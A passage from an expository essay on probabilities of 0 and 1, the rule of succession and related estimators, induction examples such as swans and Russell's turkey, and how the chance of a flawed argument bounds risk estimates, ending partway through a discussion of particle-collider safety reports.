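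He does not conclude that zeros are harmless. He concludes that the standard theory needs repair, and he would start by making conditional probability basic, as Karl Popper did in 1955. In Popper's system, P(A | B) is a quantity in its own right, and it is tied to ordinary probabilities by multiplication:

P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B)

When P(B) is 0, both sides are 0 whatever P(A | B) is, so the theory can assign P(A | B) a sensible value. For example, the probability that the dart hit the midpoint can be 1 given that it hit the midpoint, and 1/2 given that it hit either the midpoint or the point at 1/4.

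### Infinitesimal credences

Lewis suggested instead that a credence could be *infinitesimal*, meaning above 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Brian Skyrms also proposed this in 1980. In the 1960s, the logician Abraham Robinson had shown how to build a number system that includes such quantities, the *hyperreals*, and obeys the same rules of arithmetic as the real numbers. If c is a positive infinitesimal, then so are 2c and c/5, while 1/c is larger than every real number. Bernstein and Wattenberg used hyperreals in 1969 to give every point on the dart's line a positive probability.

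Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this does not work for an endless run of heads. In his example, two fair coins are tossed once a second forever, the first starting at second 1 and the other at second 2. Let *a* be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.

1. For the first coin always to land heads, it must land heads at second 1, which has a probability of 1/2, and then at every later second. So *a* is half the probability of heads at every later second.
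2. The second coin's tosses take place at exactly those later seconds, so it has the same probability of always landing heads as the first coin has from second 2 on.
3. The second coin's run is also just like the first coin's whole run, except that it starts a second later. So its probability is *a*.
4. Therefore *a* is half of *a*, which is true only if *a* is 0.

The argument uses only ordinary arithmetic, so it holds for infinitesimals too. A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the two comparisons. Ruth Weintraub, for example, accepts that the coin that starts later is more likely to land heads forever, which sounds odd because both coins are tossed infinitely many times.

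Even without coins, a number system large enough for one set of possibilities can be too small for another. Hájek describes an arms race in which one side adds numbers and the other adds outcomes, for instance by throwing the dart at a line of hyperreals. In *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, Pruss (2012) argues from the sizes of infinite sets that infinitesimals will not save regularity, and Hájek takes this to mean that the side adding outcomes can always win. To see why, we can put all the outcomes in some order and, for each one, consider the set of outcomes up to and including it. Each set contains all the earlier sets and at least one more outcome, so if every outcome has a positive probability, each set must be more probable than the ones before it. The scale of probabilities then needs at least as many values as there are outcomes.

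Easwaran's objection is more damaging to Lewis's original motive, because it applies even if infinitesimal probabilities are otherwise workable. Suppose someone has an infinitesimal credence in a claim and learns evidence that had a probability of one in a million. Her credence can grow by a factor of a million at most, and a million times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. She will never come to believe the claim unless she learns something that had an infinitesimal probability. Ordinary evidence is therefore as unlikely to persuade her as it is to persuade the people Lewis called stubborn for starting at 0.

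Easwaran also doubts that anyone could have an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary claim. Presumably the physical facts determine a person's credences, and physicists describe those facts with real numbers. But standard set theory without the axiom of choice cannot prove that there is a function from real numbers to infinitesimal hyperreals. So if the physical facts determined such credences, the connection between brain and credence would have to be more complex than we have reason to expect. He says this does not refute regularity outright, and lists other number systems that might serve it better.

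Easwaran proposes letting some possible claims have a credence of 0. On his view, a person's state of opinion includes a set of possibilities as well as numbers, and the set records the difference between "possible" and "impossible". It includes the midpoint but not a contradiction, although both have probability 0. Easwaran calls it a "numerical fallacy" to assume that every difference in confidence must be a difference in the numbers. He uses the same idea against the betting argument, since the mere possibility of losing can be a reason to refuse a bet with an expected value of exactly 0.

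This leaves the problem of comparing two claims that both have a credence of 0. In a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, all equally likely to win, each ticket must have a real-valued probability of 0, since equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. Most people would still say that "8 or 9 wins" is likelier than "7 wins." Easwaran's set comparison cannot rank these claims, because neither includes the other. Conditional credences can, because given that 7, 8 or 9 wins, "8 or 9 wins" has a credence of 2/3 and "7 wins" has a credence of 1/3.

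Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that this way of doing without regularity has limits too. Roughly, these four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational credences are real numbers.
- A rational person is more confident in one event than in another exactly when suitable relations between the sets, or suitable inequalities between her credences (conditional or not), make her so.
- If her conditional credence favors one event over another, as in the lottery example, she is more confident in that event.
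- There are two different orderings of the events in a lottery over the natural numbers such that a rational person could have either one as her ranking of how likely they are.

Philosophers have defended versions of the first three, and Thong considers the fourth at least plausible. So anyone who replaces regularity with real-valued credences and these comparisons must also give something up.

### Whether evidence deserves a probability of 1

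Updating by conditionalization creates a problem for regularity even when there are only finitely many possibilities. It gives whatever a person learns a credence of 1, because P(E | E) is P(E) divided by P(E), and it can never lower that credence afterward. If the naturalist learns that a letter from Australia reports a black swan, he is from then on certain that the letter reports one, although he may have misread the handwriting.

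Lewis's version avoids the contradiction because it covers only a person's initial credences, but it does not solve the problem of the misread letter. Easwaran points out that on the doxastic version, learning something can remove the alternatives from the set of possibilities, which then allows a credence of 1. On this version too, the naturalist cannot discover his mistake by conditionalizing.

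Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence cannot lower a credence of 1 either, but it does not create new ones. In his example, somebody inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, without becoming certain. Suppose the cloth is either green or blue, and the shopkeeper at first thinks these equally likely. She expects a green cloth to sell tomorrow with a probability of 0.4 and a blue one with 0.8, so her credence in a sale is 0.6. A look by candlelight raises her credence in green to 0.7. Her new credence in a sale is

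0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

If she had conditionalized on "the cloth is green", her credence in a sale would have become 0.4, and she could never have changed her mind about the color. With Jeffrey's rule, she can look again by daylight, raise her credence in blue from 0.3 to 0.98, and arrive at 0.792 for a sale. The drawback is that the rule takes her 0.7 credence in green as given. She has to work out by other means how strongly a look by candlelight supports green, and so whether she should have gone to 0.7 or 0.9.

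A defender of ordinary conditionalization can reply that the shopkeeper learned only that the cloth *looked* green, and can safely be certain of that. This keeps the rule, but then all evidence must consist of appearances.

Williamson, by contrast, accepts that evidence about the world has a probability of 1. In *Conditionalizing on Knowledge* (1998), he identifies a person's evidence with everything she knows. The probability of a claim on her evidence is its probability given all that knowledge, so anything she knows has a probability of 1. This probability measures what her evidence supports, and she need not feel certain of the claim. If she later loses the knowledge, for instance because she hears misleading testimony, the claim is no longer part of her evidence and its probability can fall.

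On this view, the naturalist of 1690 never had evidence that made "all swans are white" certain, since nobody can know something false. But his belief felt to him the same as knowledge. A forecaster who follows Williamson in giving probability 1 to what she knows has to work out which of her beliefs are knowledge, and she can be wrong about that.

*Giving your knowledge half a chance* considers a case in which you know that someone will flip a thousand fair coins tomorrow morning. It argues that, given everything you know, the probability that a particular coin will land tails is already almost 1 if it will in fact land tails, and almost 0 if it will land heads. One would expect 1/2 in both cases. If the argument is correct, probability given one's knowledge is a poor guide to how confident a forecaster should be.

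### Certain for now

Other defenders of credence 1 think their opponents confuse certainty with a refusal ever to reconsider. Isaac Levi distinguished the two in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). At any moment, an inquirer takes some claims for granted, and these determine which possibilities she treats as serious. She sees no serious possibility that they are false, so her credence in them is 1. But she can later have good reasons to stop taking them for granted. If the naturalist is certain that all swans are white, then sees a black swan at close range and becomes certain of that too, his certainties contradict each other, and he has to withdraw at least one.

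The naturalist can't give up his certainty by conditionalizing. Easwaran agrees that giving up a certainty probably calls for a different method, and suggests the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson introduced in 1985. It deals with which beliefs to keep and which to drop when new information contradicts them. Anyone who adopts Levi's view will find it hard to say when a surprising report is strong enough to reopen a settled question. The naturalist's colleague could use Bayes' theorem for this, but the naturalist needs a separate rule. If that rule is vague, he could dismiss every letter until he has seen the bird himself.

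Roger Clarke argues in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) that a person's credences depend on which possibilities she takes seriously at the time, and that to believe something is to have a credence of 1 in it relative to those possibilities. A surveyor measuring a garden wall would then have a credence of 1 that her measuring tape is accurate, but a lower one when measuring a railway tunnel, where she takes seriously the possibility that it has stretched. Most Bayesians would say that only her willingness to rely on the tape changed.

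Daniel Greco defends a similar view in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (2015). The view gives a simple explanation of why people who say "100%" refuse to stake their houses for a penny. The offer makes them consider the possibility of losing, and they are then no longer certain. Easwaran suggests instead that people judge bets with enormous stakes partly by something other than expected value. He notes that the refusal would otherwise prove too much, because people would also refuse such bets at credences slightly below 1.

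A temporary certainty of this kind is probably harmless for someone thinking through a problem, and it saves a lot of effort. It is riskier when one person passes a probability to another. Suppose the surveyor writes "accurate: 100%" in a notebook while building the wall, and a tunnel engineer reads it a year later. The notebook doesn't list the possibilities she had set aside. On Clarke's view the engineer has misread the number, but he could not have known that from the notebook.

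### Certainty about logic

Yudkowsky's proposal to ban probabilities of 0 and 1 altogether goes further than regularity, and it conflicts with the rules of probability, which give "it will rain or it will not" a probability of 1. Someone who gives that claim 0.99 is willing to accept 99p for a ticket that is certain to pay £1. His example of a die that lands on its edge does not remove the problem, because once the list of outcomes includes "anything else", their probabilities again add up to 1.

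Regularity leaves logical truths at probability 1, but people make mistakes in logic and arithmetic too. Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, discusses a common example, the claim that the trillionth digit of π is a 2. The claim is either a mathematical truth or a mathematical falsehood, so under the usual rules the only rational credences in it are 1 and 0. For somebody who has not looked up the digit, 1/10 seems much more sensible. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of *logical omniscience*.

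The standard reply is that the laws of probability describe an ideally rational person. Dogramaci does not see why such a person would know the trillionth digit of π, since that seems to take speed and memory more than rationality. He prefers to treat rational credences as the results of good reasoning. People may believe a theorem once they have reasoned their way to it or heard it from someone reliable, and until then they need not be certain of it. Someone who followed all the right rules of reasoning forever and without error might eventually obey the laws of probability, but rationality does not require anyone to obey them already. Easwaran's framework also allows uncertainty about theorems, because its set of possibilities may include cases that are in fact contradictory, as long as the person has not ruled them out.

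If this is right, whether a claim is logical or empirical is a poor guide to whether people should be certain of it. A student who has just finished a ten-page proof has reason to be surer that she is holding a pen than that the theorem is true. The defenders of regularity were right that a credence of 1 needs a special justification, but the fact that a claim is a logical truth does not justify that credence for someone who cannot see that it is one.

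### Finite predictions

The dart, the endless run of heads, the infinite lottery and the dispute over infinitesimals all depend on infinitely many possibilities, which most forecasts don't have. A thermometer that reports whole degrees from −90 to 60 can show 151 values, and Kemeny's method gives every one of them a positive probability. When the quantity is continuous, a forecast usually concerns a range, such as the dart landing within a thousandth of the midpoint, which has a probability of 0.002. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that infinite runs of tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice. Some other cases with a probability of 0 do come up, and he argues that ordinary probability theory can handle them if scientists choose a probability function that is regular enough for the purpose.

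Physical constants are perhaps the closest realistic example to the dart. Easwaran points out that measurements leave a range of values open for a constant, and that a scientist cannot assign a positive real probability to every exact value in the range. But she can assign a positive probability to every interval within the range, and to any value that a theory singles out, such as an exponent of exactly 2 in the law of electrostatic attraction.

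The problems about evidence and logic, by contrast, arise even in very small examples. A weather service that enters a faulty thermometer reading as certain has the same problem as the naturalist with his misread letter. An accountant can make a mistake adding ten figures. Levi's, Clarke's and Greco's defences of credence 1 also concern ordinary claims, and these are the defences a forecaster could use, provided she has some way of reopening the question.

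The dart example does not justify the naturalist's certainty that all swans are white. He had two possibilities to consider, that all swans are white and that some are not, and the mathematics allowed him to give both a positive credence.

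## What a record without exceptions says about the next case

Suppose the naturalist of 1690 gives up his certainty and asks how confident he should be. He has seen 10,000 swans, all of them white. The oldest formula for a record like this comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who worked on the problem from 1774 onward.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Let θ be the share of all swans that are white. The naturalist does not know θ, so Laplace would have him begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*, a prior being a credence that someone has before the evidence comes in. If he knew θ, and each swan were a separate random draw, the probability of n white swans in a row would be θⁿ. Since he does not know it, he averages θⁿ over all the values:

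P(first n all white) = ∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

The probability that the first n + 1 swans are all white is 1/(n + 2), by the same formula. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next swan is white, given n white ones and no others:

P(next is white | n white) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the *rule of succession*. For the next m swans, the same division gives

P(next m all white | n white) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

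After 10,000 white swans, the next one is white with a probability of 10,001/10,002, or about 0.9999. But the probability that the next 10,000 are all white is 10,001/20,001, which is only about 0.5. A small chance of an exception adds up over 10,000 draws. (It would add up faster if the naturalist learned nothing on the way. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself 10,000 times gives 0.37, and the true figure is higher because each new white swan makes him more confident of the next.)

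The English logician Augustus De Morgan gave an example with smaller numbers in 1847. If someone has examined 100 cases, all alike, and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 *against* all the remaining cases matching them. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions", but explained that our notions also draw on other knowledge, while the rule gives only the minimum that repetition supports by itself.

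*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces Laplace's example of the sunrise back to Hume. In 1739, Hume wrote that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, answered by imagining a person who has just arrived in the world and watches the sun come back each morning. That person's expectation grows with every return, but no finite number of returns makes the next one certain.

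In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. Later writers ridiculed him for this, often without quoting his next sentence, in which he says that the number is "incomparably greater" for a person who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it. The odds of 1,826,214 to 1 are for somebody who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day. For such a person, Zabell calculates, Laplace's formula gives a probability of only 0.56 that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years.

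### Giving a general law a chance

The naturalist's original claim was about *all* swans. As m grows, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) shrinks toward 0, so if the supply of swans is endless, the probability that every one is white is 0, however many white swans he has seen.

This comes from the uniform prior, which gives every exact value of θ a probability of 0, just as the dart had a probability of 0 of hitting the midpoint. "All swans are white" requires θ to be exactly 1, so it starts with a credence of 0, which Bayes' theorem cannot raise. As Zabell points out, anyone who adopts the uniform prior is certain from the outset that the law is false, even though the prior favors no share of white swans over any other. Adopting it would replace the naturalist's credence of 1 with a credence of 0, and both violate Cromwell's rule.

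The number of real swans is finite, but this raises the probability that all of them are white only a little. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered a population of N swans in which every number of white members from 0 to N was equally likely. After n swans have been observed, all white, the probability that the next is white is the same as Laplace's, and the probability that all N are white is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If there are a million swans in the world and 10,000 have been observed, all white, the probability that every swan is white is about 1%.

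Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty with a much larger family of rules, which he published in 1952. The logician W. E. Johnson had found them in the 1920s. They assume that the probability of a color on the next draw depends only on how many swans one has seen and how many of those had that color. If there are t possible colors, all treated alike at the start, this leads to

P(next has color i) = (nᵢ + k)/(n + tk)

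where nᵢ is the number of swans of color i so far, and k is a positive number. The larger k is, the more slowly the evidence changes the starting probabilities. Laplace's rule has k = 1 and t = 2.

Whatever k is, the chance that the next swan breaks a perfect record of n swans falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. This is too slow to give the law a probability above 0. The probability of never meeting an exception is a product with one factor for each future swan, equal to 1 minus the chance that this swan is an exception given that no earlier swan was. Such a product is 0 whenever the chances add up to infinity, and they do, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

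De Morgan accepted this. He wrote in 1838 that no finite experience could give any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for all time. That is reasonable for swans, but scientists come to believe general laws after many successful tests, and it seems odd to call all those beliefs certainly mistaken.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys (not the Richard Jeffrey of Jeffrey's rule) suggested in 1919 that a law should start with its own positive probability. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane made this a specific rule in 1932. According to *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), his formula contained an error, probably typographical, and later writers on the subject forgot the formula entirely.

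In the simplest version, the naturalist puts half his credence on "all swans are white" and spreads the other half evenly over the values of θ. A record of n white swans has a probability of 1 if the law is true and, as in Laplace's derivation, 1/(n + 1) if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore n + 1, and because he started at even odds, the odds on the law are now n + 1 to 1. The chance that the next swan is an exception is 1/(n + 2)². These chances have a finite sum over all n, so the probability that no exception ever appears stays above zero.

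| Swans still to come, after 10,000 white ones | Chance of at least one exception, Laplace's prior | Chance of at least one exception, Haldane's prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the next one | 1 in 10,002 | about 1 in 100 million |
| the next 1,000 | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| the next 10,000 | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| the next million | 99% | about 1 in 10,100 |
| an endless supply | 100% | 1 in 10,002 |

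Both columns use the same 10,000 swans. The "1 in 100 million" figure is unreliable because the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong is much higher than that.

The last column also depends on what the naturalist expects if the law is false. Haldane's alternative predicts an unbroken record poorly, because it treats a world where 3% of swans are white as no less likely than one where 97% are. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula, in which a number α sets how close the alternative comes to the law, and the likelihood ratio after n sightings is n/α + 1. If α is 1,000, the naturalist expects about 99.9% of swans to be white even if the law is false. The 10,000 sightings then favor "all" over "nearly all" by a factor of only 11, which raises his probability for the law from 50% to about 92%.

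In 1933, Jeffreys published a rule like Haldane's for finite populations. It gives a third of the credence each to "all", "none" and "some but not all". In 1966, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka repaired Carnap's approach. In systems like his, the prediction may also depend on how many *different* colors have turned up so far. As long as every swan has been white, "all swans are white" has a positive probability. The first black swan reduces that probability to 0, but "all swans are white or black" still has a positive probability.

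Bertrand Russell's chapter *On Induction* includes the principle that enough favorable cases, with no unfavorable ones, bring a general law as close to certainty as we like. This is true with Haldane's prior but not with Laplace's. The record cannot be used to choose between the two priors, at least by somebody who has already adopted Laplace's, because that prior rules the law out. The probability of the law does not reach 1 with either prior.

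### Bounds and estimates for things never seen

A surgeon who has performed 1,000 operations without a certain complication may want to know how common it could still be. If its rate is p and the patients are independent, the probability of a clean record in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the rate at which this would be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on a complication's rate at about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 operations without it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read reports of complication rates of zero. For a naturalist who has seen 10,000 swans, all white, the limit on swans of other colors is about 3 in 10,000.

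The 95% means that if the rate were above 3/n, a record without exceptions would turn up less than 5% of the time. Concluding that the rate is below 3/n with a probability of 95% would also require a prior. With a uniform prior, the corresponding limit is almost the same, about 3/(n + 1).

Even a low limit can leave the next case very uncertain. *The First Positive* applies the rule to the false-positive rate of a medical test and gets an upper limit of 3 in 13,000. The condition is so rare that only 1.7% of positive results would be correct at this limit, while all of them would be correct at the lower limit of 0. A patient who gets the first positive result can therefore learn very little from the test's long clean record about whether to believe the result.

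The limits also become too pessimistic when added together. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and each type of part has gone through 1,000 trials without a failure. Adding the ten upper limits gives a failure rate of 3% for the machine, although it is very unlikely that all ten parts fail as often as their upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for this pessimism.

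Using a prior avoids the problem, but we again have to choose which prior to use. After 10,000 white swans, Laplace's uniform prior gives the next swan a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of having another color. The prior Jeffreys proposed as a neutral starting point gives about 1 in 20,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that when an event has never occurred, it is better to use what is known about it than to look for a prior that contains no information.

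In the *sampling of species* problem, statisticians estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, without having a list of the possible kinds. Zabell (1991) dates the statistical work on this problem to R. A. Fisher. I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. This *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations.

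A birdwatcher, for example, records 20 birds on a lake:

| Species | Mallard | Coot | Swan | Heron | Grebe | Teal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds seen | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three species appear once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on the list is 3/20, or 15%. To see why, pick one of the 20 birds at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new to the list only if no other bird of its species was there, and this is true of 3 birds out of 20. (Strictly, this estimates the chance that the 20th bird was new, but for long lists the chance for the next bird is nearly the same.)

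The birdwatcher can make this estimate even if she can't name any of the missing species. This partly answers the worry that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities they have never imagined, because she can estimate their combined probability without knowing how likely each one is.

However, the method fails for the naturalist's swans. He has seen one color 10,000 times and no color exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new color is 0/10,000. If he took this as his credence, he would again be certain that the next swan will be white. The estimate is informative when a record contains some rarities, which a record without exceptions does not. He would do better with the rule of three, which allows for non-white swans at a rate of up to 3 in 10,000.

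### Exchangeability

All these methods assume *exchangeability*, which means that rearranging a sequence of cases does not change its probability. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the sequence white, white, black has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and black, white, white has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

Around 1930, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if someone regards an endless sequence of cases as exchangeable, her credences are the same as if there were a fixed but unknown share θ and she had a prior over its values. With almost any such prior, a long enough record will lead her to expect future frequencies close to the past ones. Zabell considers this a profound solution to Hume's problem of induction. But she still has to decide whether the past and future cases are exchangeable, and most of Hume's difficulty seems to remain in that decision.

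Laplace knew that the past is sometimes no guide. He wrote that it would be absurd to take earlier coin throws into account if people change the coin before every throw. Applying his calculation to the sunrise is doubtful for a different reason. The philosopher John Norton notes that it treats the sunrises as probabilistically independent, but anything that stopped the Earth from turning tomorrow would probably prevent the sunrise the day after too.

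For the naturalist, assuming exchangeability means treating a swan in Western Australia like one more swan on the Thames. His 10,000 swans all lived in or near Europe, so they might be a fair sample of European swans and still be a poor guide to Australian ones. Another 10,000 from the same lakes would not have helped, because he needed a few from somewhere else.

A record without exceptions also can't show whether the order of the observations matters. If 30 of the 10,000 swans had been grey, and all 30 had come in the last month or from the far north, the observer could have seen that color depended on time or place. But 10,000 white swans look the same in any order. An all-white record makes him most confident about the next swan, but that confidence assumes that order doesn't matter, which he can't check from the colors alone.

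### The chicken and the turkey

The assumption can fail, as it does for Russell's chicken, whose keeper feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. Russell used the example to argue that repetition can make an expectation more and more probable but never quite certain, because "there sometimes is a failure at the last".

Taleb's turkey comes from *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan*. Suppose the turkey has been fed every day for 1,000 days and applies the methods above on the last evening. By Laplace's rule, the farmer will feed it tomorrow with probability 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. By the rule of three, the rate of days without food is no more than 0.3%. Haldane's prior gives a chance of about one in a million that it will miss a meal tomorrow, and the Good–Turing estimate gives a chance of exactly 0 that anything new will happen. The first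 three figures had grown more reassuring since the first day.

The arithmetic is correct, but the days are not exchangeable, because the farmer has a date in mind. Suppose the turkey considers only two hypotheses, that the farmer will feed it for the rest of a long natural life, or that he will feed it for 1,000 days and then have it slaughtered. Under both, 1,000 meals in a row had a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the meals are no evidence either way. A turkey that started with a credence of 1% in the second hypothesis would still have 1% on the last evening, about ten times the risk given by Laplace's rule.

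The turkey might also consider a third hypothesis, that the farmer decides at random each morning whether to slaughter it. Every peaceful day is evidence against this hypothesis, and the credence it loses goes to the other two in proportion to what they already have. Each meal then makes the planned slaughter slightly *more* probable.

The turkey would have to get its 1% from something other than its meals, such as some idea of why farmers keep turkeys. Somebody who knows farming should be far less confident of the turkey's next meal than the count of past meals would suggest. Laplace's caveat about the sunrise also concerns outside knowledge, but there it raises confidence, because somebody who knows astronomy should be far more confident of tomorrow's sunrise than the count of past sunrises would suggest. Forecasters have methods that allow for a changing process, but those also need some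 assumption about how it might change.

Russell admits that knowledge of the mechanism also rests on past cases, because the only evidence for the laws of motion is that they have held so far. But that evidence is much broader than a list of sunrises, since it includes everything else that moves. The laws also show what could stop the sunrise without breaking them, such as a collision with a large enough body, and astronomers can look for such a body.

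Russell remarks that color varies a great deal within many animal species, so generalizations about color are especially liable to error. In his view, someone who had seen only white swans and did not know this might still have been right to think that all swans were *probably* white, because a probability depends on the evidence a person has. So the existence of black swans does not show that he judged his evidence badly. A European naturalist who knew how much color varies had a reason to be less confident that all swans were white, even before reports of black swans arrived from Australia.

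## How the chance that a model is wrong limits its confidence

The naturalist's estimate of a 1 in 100 million chance that the next swan would be an exception was unreliable, because one of the assumptions behind it could so easily be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expresses this problem as a formula. The paper is about catastrophes to which scientists assign tiny probabilities, but the formula applies to any probability derived from an argument.

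### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. An expert who calculates a probability for X takes her own argument for granted, so what she has really calculated is P(X | A). The probability of X itself is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, he thinks the catastrophe still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Adding the two gives a total of about one in a million, a thousand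 times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

The same thing happens at the other end of the scale. Suppose an engineer's model gives a dam a probability of 0.999999 of surviving the winter. The model is sound with a probability of 0.99, and if it is not, the dam survives with a probability of 0.9. Then

0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.999

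The chance of a collapse has gone from one in a million to about 1 in 1,000. With the same two guesses about the model, other starting figures give these results:

| Model's probability that the dam survives | Chance of collapse according to the model | Chance of collapse, allowing for a flawed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 92 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 500 |
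| 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

The engineer's own confidence cannot go above 0.999, however close to 1 the model's figure gets. Refining the model's output from 0.999999 to 1 barely raises her confidence. Checking the model until the chance of a flaw falls from 1% to 0.1% would cut the chance of collapse roughly tenfold.

Ord and colleagues discuss reports that call a catastrophe impossible. Such a report supports only the claim that P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound, is 0. The overall probability P(X) can still be above 0, because the argument may be flawed. The expert can address some doubts within her own work, for instance by proving one step in two different ways, but she cannot fully allow for a flaw in the whole argument without a further argument about the first one.

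### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually separate doubts about a model from doubts about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory. They split the soundness of an argument into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and a correct calculation (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

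"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. An astronomer estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can use Newton's mechanics as the theory, although it would be useless for electrons in an atom. Her model is a description of which bodies matter and where they are, and her calculation works out their paths. The last factor is simply P(C) because Ord and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct calculation doesn't depend on whether the theory and model are adequate.

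Each type of failure has happened. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactive decay, which generates additional heat and was then unknown. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

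To estimate how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. A statistical model by Murat Cokol and colleagues suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. For calculation errors, Ord and colleagues use hospital drug charts. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of roughly 5% of administrations, and 15–40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1–2% of doses were wrong. People who estimate risks have more time to check their arithmetic than nurses do, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

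These rates are only loosely related to the quantity in the formula. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics, and some retractions are for fraud. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the rates could also be too low. Ord and colleagues also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, but most of the flaws were slips in rounding or copying, and probably few changed a conclusion. Still, the evidence makes it hard to defend a one in a billion chance of a flaw for any argument longer than a few lines.

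### The collider safety reports

In 1999, physicists had to consider whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York, could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Arnon Dar and colleagues estimated the risk using cosmic rays, natural high-energy particles that collide in space. If these collisions made dangerous lumps of strange matter, stars would absorb some of them and explode, and astronomers would see the explosions. Dar's team calculated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of operation from the observed rate of exploding stars.

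Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the case for safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because survivors would find themselves on an intact planet even in a universe where the disasters were common. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the earlier figure. Ord and colleagues emphasize that the experts had missed the gap, but correcting it did not raise the estimate. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't always mean that the risk is higher than estimated.

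The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was that it might make black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once. In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it.

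CERN then commissioned work from Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who in 2008 gave three arguments, each of which takes over if the one before it fails:

- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then already have made equally dangerous ones.
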